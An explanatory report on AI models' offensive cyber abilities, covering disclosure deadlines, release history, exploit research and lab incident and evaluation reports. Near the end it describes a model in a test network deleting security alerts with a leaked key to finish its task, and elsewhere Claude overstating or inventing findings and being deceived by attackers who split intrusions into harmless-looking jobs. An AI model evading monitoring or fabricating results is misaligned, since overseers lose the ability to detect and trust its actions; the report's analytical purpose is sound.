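# AI models that find software vulnerabilities: how announcements of their offensive abilities shape release decisions, public debate and regulation

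## Vulnerabilities, exploits and the ways of disclosing them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is a working method or program that takes advantage of one. People have long hunted for vulnerabilities by hand, some to repair them and some to break in, and AI models can now do much of that work. Since 2025 AI companies have announced such abilities. The announcements have led companies to restrict who may use certain models, and the US government to issue an executive order and an export-control order. Arguments over the announcements depend on what happens to a flaw after somebody finds it.

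### The life of one flaw

In a hypothetical example, phone apps use a small open-source library to open photographs. Each photo file begins with the image's size, and the library sets aside that much memory without checking that the rest of the file fits. An attacker can send a photo whose contents spill into neighbouring memory and, with enough care, can make the phone run the spilled bytes as instructions.

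On day 0 a researcher reports the flaw privately to the library's maintainers and to a company that builds the library into its phones. On day 20 a maintainer adds the missing size check to the library's public code. The phone company copies the fix into its own version, tests it and sends out an update on day 60. The researcher publishes the details on day 90. By then most owners have installed the update, and some never will. Until a fix exists the flaw is a zero-day, meaning one that the software's maker does not know of or has not patched. (Statistics on attacks use the word more narrowly, for a flaw that attackers were already using when it became public.)

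An attacker can get ahead of the defenders at several points in this timeline. Before day 20, the attacker has to discover the flaw independently. From day 20 to day 60, the fix is in public code but not yet on any phone. The same gap occurs with Linux, whose central developers publish a fix that Ubuntu, Android and others must then add to their own versions. According to *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), that often takes dozens of days and sometimes more than half a year. More broadly, *PoCEvolve* (2026) reports that the patch came before public disclosure for 97.1% of the CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) in its dataset, by a median of 18 days.

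Once the phone update ships, an attacker can also compare it with the previous version, a technique called diffing. The two programs are nearly identical, so the few changed instructions show where the size check was missing, and every phone that has not yet updated is a target. After the flaw is published on day 90, attackers can learn about it without diffing.

The time taken to fix reported flaws varies widely. Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days in widely used software, publishes a list of its reports, *Reporting Transparency*. The version of 3 November 2026 shows that the maintainers of the font library FreeType fixed each of four reported flaws within four days, while Samsung's mobile division took 36 to 77 days. Six reports had passed their deadline without a fix, five of them about Google's own Android and Pixel products. For most of the fixed flaws, the list gives the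 date when the first user's device received protection as "Unknown".

Installing patches is slower still. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days to patch a flaw that attackers are known to use. Attackers are quicker. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its figure from the security company Rapid7. The two numbers come from different data, so the difference between them doesn't measure how long systems stay exposed, but it is large enough to show that attackers usually move first.

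### Where fixing and exploiting part ways

Someone who wants to repair the photo library and someone who wants to break into phones must both start by finding the missing check, working out which files reach it, and building a photo that makes the library misbehave. Security researchers call that photo a proof of concept. Defenders use it to convince a doubtful maintainer that the flaw is real, and later to test whether the patch worked. Over 70% of the patches that *PoCEvolve* examined contained no test files, so people who depend on the software have little means of confirming the flaw or the fix. To address this, *PoCEvolve* presents a program that automatically generates proofs of concept from patches. An attacker who runs it on the same patch gets the first draft of an exploit. It is hard to see how an AI company could train a model to do this work well for defenders without also making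 it able to do the offensive work.

After the proof of concept the two jobs differ. The attacker may still have to get past a phone's other protections, which can be difficult, but needs only one exploit that works on enough targets. The phone company needs a patch that works on every phone. Silvanovich (2026), in *How to fix a bug in a fix*, divides the company's task into six stages:

- triage, in which staff check the report and assign it to a developer
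- writing the patch
- testing
- review by partners, such as mobile carriers
- delivery
- activation, which often means a restart

In an emergency, companies triage the flaw and write the patch quickly, and partners usually make exceptions, so testing and delivery determine how long a fix takes to reach users. A bad update can "brick" a phone, leaving it unable to work or even to receive a corrected update, so companies send updates to a few users first and watch for problems. Many devices check for updates only at intervals, and owners put off restarting them.

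A model that writes a patch in minutes therefore speeds up a stage that was seldom the slow one when speed mattered most. Some companies can avoid the slow stages by using feature flags, switches controlled by a remote server, to turn off a vulnerable feature without shipping new code. Apple turned off Group FaceTime this way in 2019, when a flaw let callers eavesdrop. A company can test such a switch in advance, but it must already have built one for the part of the program that turns out to be broken.

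### Coordinated disclosure and the 90 days

The researcher in the example followed coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to the maker and publishes it after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days. Publishing a flaw immediately helps attackers exploit it before a patch exists, but keeping it secret indefinitely gives the maker little reason to hurry. In an economic model by Arora and colleagues, the best deadline lies between these extremes, giving the maker enough time to patch the flaw while still pressing it to act. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats this model as the standard account.

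Project Zero's version became the reference point. Under its *90+30 policy*, in force from 2021, a maker had 90 days to release a patch. If it met the deadline, the team published details of the flaw 30 days after the patch. If it didn't, the team published them on day 90, though a maker about to finish could ask for 14 more days. The limit was seven days for flaws that attackers were already exploiting. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced that the team would also publicly name the maker and the product about a week after each report, without giving technical details.

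Landolt and colleagues name three conditions under which this arrangement protects users. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the maker must patch it before somebody else rediscovers it, and users must install the patch before attackers can turn it into an exploit. AI makes all three conditions harder to meet.

Keeping a flaw secret used to depend on few people being able to find it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in software where it once found a few a year. Anyone with a comparable model can search the same code. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different people are finding the same flaws more often as models improve, though it gives no rate. Many of them will be honest researchers filing duplicate reports, but a software maker cannot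 tell from those reports how many others found the flaw and kept quiet.

AI speeds up patching by helping to write fixes, but it also slows patching down by overwhelming maintainers with reports. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities, about one in eight. Some of the reports were only days old, so the share will rise. But the models had produced 37,966 candidate findings, of which outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376. Anthropic describes human checking as the bottleneck.

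The time from patch to exploit has shrunk the most. Landolt and colleagues estimate that it has fallen from days or weeks to hours, and Silvanovich now treats it as zero, which she calls a "reasonable, though imperfect" model of attackers' behaviour. Experiments support this trend even with weak models. Using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, *PoCEvolve* generated working proofs of concept for 58.4% of the flaws in its test. The average cost per flaw was between 3 and 25 cents in all its set-ups. A proof of concept can fall well short of a usable attack, so this cost measures how cheaply someone can locate and trigger a flaw.

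It is less clear how much of this has reached real attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Yet Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*, reports that AI appeared in only 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026. The true share may be higher, since an attacker who uses a model to write an exploit may leave no trace of it, but the figure is still a reason not to attribute every fast attack to AI.

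In November 2026, Google's Project Zero and Anthropic both shortened their deadlines. Project Zero dropped its 30-day wait after a patch and now publishes 90 days after the report, whether or not a fix exists. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's limit becomes 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. Under a 60-day limit, the photo library flaw would be published on the day the phone update ships. Under a 30-day limit, it would be published a month earlier, with every phone exposed, unless the company moves faster.

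Disclosure deadlines are meant to make companies fix flaws faster, but the software makers whom Silvanovich consulted doubted that a sudden change would achieve this. They feared that it would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers. They also expected companies to put Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones from other people, or to give up on a deadline they could not meet. Project Zero therefore chose a gradual schedule. Anthropic allows for slow cases by agreeing separate timetables for critical infrastructure and for flaws in a technical standard. Its new deadlines also exclude AI findings that no human has reviewed, and *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) notes that the company did not say which deadline applies to those.

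The two policies differ in substance only on whether to withhold full technical details after a patch. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company will generally wait 30 days before publishing them, so that users have time to install the patch. Silvanovich argues that such a wait creates a false sense of secrecy, since attackers can work out the flaw from the patch. If the time from patch to exploit is near zero, Silvanovich is right about capable attackers, and the delay hinders only those who cannot compare the patched and unpatched code or get a model to do it for them.

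### Disclosing a flaw, a capability or an incident

The practices described so far apply to software flaws, where the finder can notify the software's maker and wait for a patch. AI companies also make two other kinds of announcement. An incident disclosure is a public report that an AI model was used in a real intrusion, or carried one out itself. A capability disclosure is a public statement, with or without evidence, that a model can find or exploit vulnerabilities at a given level. It often appears in a system card, the document in which a company reports a model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards. Capability disclosures have no equivalent of the 90-day deadline for flaws, and a patch can't remove a capability.

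A company may have several reasons for announcing that its model can find vulnerabilities. It may want to warn defenders, so that they fix old software and update more often before attackers have similar tools. It may want governments to know what is coming. It may also want to attract customers, since finding flaws that nobody else found is good advertising for a model, or to influence the rules that will bind it and its competitors. A company can have all these motives at once, and an announcement made for profit can still be accurate. Evidence helps readers judge the announcement, but much of it is withheld under coordinated disclosure.

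Until a flaw is patched, the finder cannot responsibly show it to anyone except the software's maker. Outsiders then cannot tell whether it is real, how serious it is, whether someone had already reported it, or whether an exploit works on a system with its normal protections on. They also cannot see how much human help and computing the model needed, or how many attempts failed for each success. These details of the model's work stay hidden even after the patch unless the company that ran the model publishes them.

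Anthropic keeps a public ledger of 7,349 entries, each containing a hash, a string of characters computed from the text of a finding. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but when Anthropic later publishes the finding, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. A matching hash does not show that the flaw was real or new, and the date on which Anthropic committed to the text comes from the company's own records. To judge whether the findings are valid, outsiders rely on firms that Anthropic engaged, which confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. Anthropic acknowledges that this share includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

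The ledger is also less useful when Anthropic is late in opening it. In mid-2026 the security company VulnCheck complained that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without publication. In November Anthropic said that it still held overdue reports of serious flaws, and gave the maintainers 30 more days. Contracts can also restrict evidence. Organisations with early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model through Project Glasswing worked under confidentiality agreements. Tech Brew reported in May 2026 that the organisations had requested these agreements themselves and that Anthropic had later loosened them. Government bodies can sometimes test a model directly, chiefly Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

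### Ways of limiting a release

A company that believes its own capability disclosure has to decide who may use the model. In a staged release, it makes the model available to successively wider groups. Trusted access means giving vetted users a model, or a less restricted version of it, that the public cannot use. For example, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program adjusts Claude's safeguards for security professionals. A misuse classifier is a separate model that monitors requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. As described above, dangerous requests are hard to identify because a request for a proof of concept can look the same whether a maintainer or a thief sends it.

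The first two methods are meant to give defenders a head start, a period in which they have a capability that attackers lack. Landolt and colleagues have built a game-theoretic model of how long this period should last. All three methods depend on the company keeping control of the AI model. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model or control its use, because anyone can download its parameters.

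## Earlier disputes over releasing offensive tools, 1995 to 2024

Staged release is older than the AI companies that now use it. In February 1995 the programmers Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema planned to release the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN) in stages. A few expert sites would get an early version, selected major sites would get a test version on 15 March, and everybody else could download the program from 5 April. Dietz (1995) passed the schedule on to a mailing list of system administrators in *Summary*. People argued about SATAN in much the same terms as they later argued about AI models.

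### SATAN, 1995

SATAN examined computers over a network and listed the weaknesses it found, with instructions for fixing each one. The test version checked for eleven weaknesses, all already public, and did not break into anything. Farmer and Venema wrote that they also had more intrusive tools, which they did not intend to release. A similar program, Internet Security Scanner, had already been on the internet for two years.

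The dispute was about how easy SATAN was to use. In *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), the CERT Coordination Center, a US emergency-response team for the internet, acknowledged that the flaws were not new but warned that an easy and widely available tool raised the danger for sites that had not fixed them. The press was less restrained, and Brown (1995), in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*, quoted an industry newspaper that likened the release to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". Farmer's employer, Silicon Graphics, told him to release SATAN only to its customers, turn it into a product with the company, or drop it. He refused and left, as he told Farrow (2014) in *Interview with Dan Farmer*.

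Defenders used their early access to SATAN. CERT had a pre-release copy, and two days before the launch it published a list of the weaknesses SATAN would look for, with advice on fixing them and detecting scans. University of Pennsylvania administrators planned to scan their network on the morning of the release, a few hours before outsiders could, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *SATAN program may wreak havoc on Internet* (1995).

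Two days after the launch, Klaus (1995) joked in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* that the internet had survived the hordes. Klaus thought few intruders would bother with SATAN because it needed several other programs and 32 megabytes of memory, a lot at the time. But Klaus had written the rival scanner, and advertised a new version of it in the same message. Two days was also too short to judge SATAN's effect, and Klaus had no figures on break-ins. In 2014, Farmer concluded that "the Internet survived", but it could have survived even if SATAN had led to many break-ins.

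The evidence on whether defenders fixed their systems is better. In late 1996 Farmer used SATAN to scan more than 2,200 websites without asking their owners. *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack* (Garfinkel, 1996) reported that 31% of the sites were highly vulnerable and another 34% somewhat vulnerable. Those figures are for banks, credit unions, newspapers, federal agencies and sex sites. Farmer's own tables in *Conclusions and Recommendations* give 17% and 16% for a random comparison group of 469 hosts. Farmer had no survey from before the release, so these figures can't be used to tell whether SATAN helped or hurt. But many prominent sites still had well-known holes 20 months after anyone could find them for free.

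### Export controls on "intrusion software", 2013 to 2022

Farmer and Venema had decided for themselves who would get their tool, but in December 2013 governments tried to make that kind of decision by law. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about forty countries on exports of arms and of goods with military uses, added controls on tools for "intrusion software". France and Britain had proposed the controls out of concern for human rights, according to comments that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and its allies sent to the US government about how to apply them (EFF, 2015).

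The list does not bind the United States by itself. In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, proposed a rule to implement it. The law firm Hughes Hubbard's *Uncertain fate of cybersecurity export rule following congressional inquiry* summarises the definition of intrusion software as software that evades detection or defeats protective measures, and that can extract data or change how a program runs. The proposed rule covered systems that make, operate, deliver or communicate with such software. Exporters would need a licence to send them to any country except Canada.

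Many exploits fit that definition, regardless of who writes them or why. The rule controlled the tools for making and delivering exploits, not the exploits themselves, but defenders use those tools too. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, called the wording overbroad and vague and predicted that it would damage American defensive companies. EFF warned that officials could read it to include vulnerability reporting and fuzzing (feeding a program large amounts of odd input to see what breaks it). Britain's version of the same controls didn't cover either activity.

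The draft also put coordinated disclosure at risk. According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana's *United States to renegotiate controls on intrusion software*, an American would usually have needed a licence to share the controlled know-how with a foreigner. If officials had applied that requirement to vulnerability reports, a researcher would have had to wait for permission before warning a foreign software maker. Cisco, Google, Symantec and FireEye objected, according to eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*, partly because security firms employ researchers in many countries.

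Within about ten weeks, the department had received hundreds of complaints and said it would write a second version of the rule (The Washington Times, 2015). Instead, the US government went back to its Wassenaar partners to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and the handling of cyber incidents from the controls on technology. The American rule that took effect in March 2022 included a broad exception that lets companies export to most countries without a licence. It had taken eight years to write controls that defenders could accept. In June 2026 the US government turned to export controls again, this time for an AI model.

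### GPT-2's staged release, 2019

OpenAI brought the dispute to AI with GPT-2, a model that continued any text it received and had nothing to do with software flaws. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model "an experiment" and cited cybersecurity as a field with long experience of such debates. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, later co-founded Anthropic.

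OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes and released them one at a time, from smallest to largest. The sizes below come from OpenAI's own report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The last date comes from Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

| Date in 2019 | Model released | OpenAI's stated reasons |
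|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Larger versions might produce deceptive or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | Much less risky than the full model, and many others could already train its equal |
| August | 774 million | Little sign of misuse, useful applications, and lessons from research partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse, and text only slightly more convincing than the previous model's |

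Four universities and institutes had access to the larger models before the public did, either under a legal agreement or through a restricted interface. This was an early form of trusted access, but its purpose was to study misuse and detection, and the partners had no systems of their own to repair.

Academic researchers accused OpenAI of hype within a day of the GPT-2 announcement. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summarised their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret only to attract attention. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* noted that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo, so a wave of stories about a model too dangerous to release appeared on the same day. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, called the results "interesting but not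 surprising" in TechTalks' *Why OpenAI’s fake news warnings are a bit overblown* (2019), and thought dozens of other labs could have produced them within a month or two.

Howard rejected the first complaint, arguing that showing what is possible is often the hardest step, and that a sudden release would resemble a zero-day because no one would have time to prepare. But he estimated that copying the model would cost about $100,000, which a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily pay and small organisations trying to defend themselves could not. He did not decide whether OpenAI should release the model.

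In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University did publish a version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, described in *OpenGPT-2*, while OpenAI was still withholding its own. Secrecy had kept a model of that size from the public for about six months, longer than Lipton's remark would suggest, though partly because some people who could have released a copy chose not to.

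Solaiman and colleagues looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring public forums, including ones with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people discussing how to misuse the model, but no direct misuse and only a few explicit plans. The people discussing misuse showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The researchers attributed the discussion to media coverage of GPT-2's launch. If they were right, OpenAI's warning itself got some people interested in misusing the model, although apparently not people capable of doing so.

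Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this result has limits. They could not see what skilled criminals or governments were doing in private, and they knew that several governments had experimented with language models. Even an absence of misuse would not settle the original dispute, because the delay might have prevented harm or the model might never have been very dangerous.

No strong defence emerged during the nine months either. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but said in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that this was not accurate enough for the detector to be used alone. In August the company had said that a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

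### Attack and defence with language models, 2024

By 2024 researchers were testing whether language models could exploit software flaws. For *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 publicly known flaws that some systems would not yet have patched. All were in software the team could run in isolation, and most were in web applications. Their agent, a program that lets a model use tools and act on the results, had only 91 lines of code. It gave the model a terminal, a web browser, web search and a code interpreter, and its prompt encouraged the model to be creative and not give up.

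GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when given the public description of each and five attempts. It succeeded in 40% of single attempts. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none. Two standard scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, also found none, though the team could not run them on several of the flaws. Fang and colleagues estimated the cost at $8.80 per successful exploit, compared with $25 for a human expert, but the human figure is based on a rough guess that the work would take half an hour.

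Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one of the 15 flaws (7%). It identified the right flaw in five cases but failed to exploit four of them, so the descriptions must have helped with more than finding the flaws. Fang and colleagues noticed that the agent tended to pick one type of attack and keep trying variations of it. They expected better planning, or several agents working together, to raise the success rate.

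Fang and colleagues told OpenAI about the results before publishing, and OpenAI asked them not to make the prompts public. They agreed, but offered to share the prompts on request. Leaving the prompts out limited what readers could check. Another team had reported much weaker results. Fang and colleagues suspected that the prompt explained most of the difference, but said it was hard to tell because the other team had not published the details of its agent. Readers without the prompt could not test that suspicion either.

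Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, rejected the paper's conclusion, noting that the dataset was small and consisted mostly of common types of flaw in web software. Rohlf had already disputed the same group's earlier work in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*. GPT-4 exploited nine of the eleven flaws that became public after its training data ended, so it had not simply memorised the answers, but it might have found some of them with its web search tool. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 could carry out an attack from a description, but weaker evidence that it could devise an attack itself.

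In the University of Illinois' *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites*, Daniel Kang, one of the researchers, suggested a limited model for the public and a separate one for authorised developers. AI companies later adopted this approach. GPT-4's scores are now outdated. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches on its own.

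The first prominent defensive result came a few months after Fang's paper and involved finding flaws, the step at which GPT-4 had done worst. On 1 November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep, an agent from Project Zero and Google DeepMind, had found a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a database program built into phones and browsers. The researchers had shown the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that remained. They reported the flaw in early October, and the developers fixed it the same day, before it appeared in an official release. Google believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding such a flaw in widely used software, although a team in a US government contest had used AI to find a less serious SQLite bug earlier that year. The researchers called their results highly experimental and thought a fuzzer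 built for the target would probably do at least as well.

### Cyber ability becomes a threshold

OpenAI improvised its release plan for GPT-2 after it had trained the model and become worried about it. In 2023 and 2024, the leading labs began to write down in advance which abilities would make them withhold a model. Landolt and colleagues describe three such documents: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each sets capability thresholds above which the lab must add safeguards or withhold the model.

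The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, rated cybersecurity risk as low, medium, high or critical. A model could reach "high" by developing exploits against well-defended targets without human help, and "critical" by developing working zero-day exploits against many such targets, also without help. OpenAI would release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or below. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 had two cyber thresholds, one for fully automating opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations and one for enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy set formal thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, but listed cyber operations only as an ability that needed further investigation.

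Models at the time were well below these thresholds. OpenAI rated GPT-4o, which it released a month after Fang's paper, "low" for cybersecurity. That rating is consistent with GPT-4's 87% success rate, because Fang and colleagues had tested known flaws, mostly in web applications, while OpenAI's upper levels concerned hardened targets and zero-days. Landolt and colleagues criticise the frameworks because thresholds determine whether a lab may release a model, but not who should get it first or how long everyone else should wait.

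## Labs report AI attacks and mass bug finding, 2025 to March 2026

By late 2025, leading labs were regularly saying that their models would soon reach the thresholds for dangerous cyber abilities. In November, OpenAI rated its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below "High" for cybersecurity but expected models to cross that level "in the near future". It repeated the prediction word for word in the system card for its next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex. Anthropic, meanwhile, had begun publishing reports on criminals and spies who misused Claude.

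### The November 2025 espionage report

The best known of these incident disclosures is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and did not name the victims.

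The attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary open-source security tools. Their software split each intrusion into small jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked like routine technical work, and the operators claimed to be security professionals testing a client's defences. Claude surveyed networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from surveying a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In an earlier case, which Anthropic called "vibe hacking", people directed the intrusions much more closely.

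Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but did not publish the calculation. The percentage depends heavily on what counts as work. If work is measured in requests, almost any automated tool does most of it, since a network scanner sends thousands of messages for every command a person types. The estimate also leaves out the effort of building the attack software. It is reasonable evidence that people rarely intervened once an attack was running, but it doesn't show that Claude supplied 80 to 90% of the skill.

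Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic gave no error rate, so outsiders can't work out how much labour the attackers saved.

### What the critics doubted

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the network addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that security companies often release after an intrusion so that defenders can look for them in their own systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained about this in CyberScoop and added that the techniques were all off the shelf. The Stack quoted a consultant who scored the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Anthropic's report also appeared without statements from the affected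 organisations or analysis by independent researchers, which a columnist in SC Media noted typically accompany disclosures of state espionage.

Other critics doubted how autonomous the operation had been. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* summarised their view that Anthropic had probably played down the human role. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quoted a sceptic who asked why models gave these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time while everybody else got flattery and refusals. But Anthropic's 80 to 90% figure was the share of the work done by AI, not its success rate. Most of the intrusions failed, though an attacker who can easily retry may tolerate many failures.

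Some critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quoted the security researcher Daniel Card, who called the affair a "marketing stunt". When a US senator responded to the report by calling for urgent regulation, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies already in the lead. LeCun feared that such rules would eliminate open-weight models, which Meta was then releasing.

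Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, described a split between respected experts who urged defenders to invest immediately and many in the industry who were underwhelmed. These positions are compatible, because attackers can gain a great deal from automating familiar techniques even if the report describing that automation is thin.

### The House hearing

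On 26 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to testify on 17 December, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) first reported. The committee wrote that the incident showed what a state could do with a commercial American model even when the company selling it had strong safeguards. The letter cited only Anthropic's report and a Wall Street Journal article on the same campaign, so it showed the report's influence but did not confirm its claims.

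Anthropic sent Logan Graham instead of Amodei. Graham heads the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. The House Homeland Security Committee published the transcript as *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), which contains Anthropic's fullest answers to its critics.

Graham said Anthropic had collected the missing indicators and taken steps to share them with partners, including rival labs with which it had agreements. This may have helped the partners, but it left everyone else unable to check the report. Graham gave three reasons for blaming China: the network the attackers used to hide their location, a list of targets that matched China's known interests, and working hours that followed the Chinese workday, including lunch breaks and national holidays. An impostor could fake the working hours fairly easily. The network is potentially stronger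 evidence, but Anthropic did not publish the technical details.

Graham conceded Beaumont's point about technique, saying the campaign had produced no fundamentally new methods. Anthropic considered the speed and scale new. It preliminarily estimated that Claude, directed by one human operator, had done the work of a ten-person team. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, asked why detection had taken about two weeks. Graham answered that the attackers had hidden their location, deceived the model, and divided the work into pieces that looked harmless separately. Magaziner thought a request to find vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately, although defenders routinely make the same request.

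The hearing gives some support to the suspicion of lobbying. Graham used the campaign to argue for permanent legal authority for CAISI, the government's model-testing centre, better intelligence-sharing channels, and continued limits on exports of advanced chips to China. He reasoned that the spies had needed an American model, which allowed an American company to catch them, and that China could build its own if it had enough chips. But Anthropic had published its proposals for transparency rules in July, before it detected the campaign, and none of Graham's requests would have restricted open-weight models.

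Some lawmakers described the campaign in stronger terms than Anthropic had. Magaziner called it the first known AI-powered cyberattack by China "against our country". Graham's written statement described the targets more broadly, as foreign governments and global companies, some of which may have been American. Much of the questioning was about other matters, such as chip sales, immigration and the electricity that data centres use. Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chaired the session, ended it by proposing a working group with industry that would report to Congress.

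Anthropic kept publishing such reports. Malpedia, a catalogue of cyber threats, lists 37 separately labelled actors under the company's September 2026 report and one under its November 2025 report.

### OpenAI's warning and its first "High" model

A week before the hearing, OpenAI warned about its unreleased models. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), dated 10 December, said the company was planning as though each new model could reach "High", a level it defined as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended remote systems, or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

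OpenAI's main evidence was that scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve hidden text, had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI offered no results for the coming models, and outsiders had no way to test them. The company's wording was more cautious than the press coverage. OpenAI said it was preparing for its models to reach the "high" level, but Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that they likely would.

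Eight weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but could not rule it out. OpenAI had studied past attacks that did severe harm and found that each needed three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It used one test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass its thresholds on all three.

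GPT-5.3-Codex's improvement over GPT-5.2-Codex was uneven. The two models performed about the same on professional-level capture-the-flag exercises. To test consistency, OpenAI used CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications. It ran 34 of the tasks three times each, without showing the model the source code or a description of the flaw. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 90% of the time and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%, a difference of about three attempts in 102. OpenAI had previously judged GPT-5.2-Codex too inconsistent for High, so on this test a model below the High threshold scored nearly as well as one above it.

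GPT-5.3-Codex improved more in OpenAI's simulated networks, where a model must plan and complete a whole intrusion. It completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so the score shows what the model could sometimes do. The networks were tidier than real ones and did not represent hardened targets, where defenders might interrupt an attack.

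In one scenario, the model set off too many alerts and the system locked it out. It then found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log, used it to delete the alerts, and finished the task. OpenAI closed the gap and recorded a failure because the model kept trying similar tricks without success, but that result understates the initiative the model showed.

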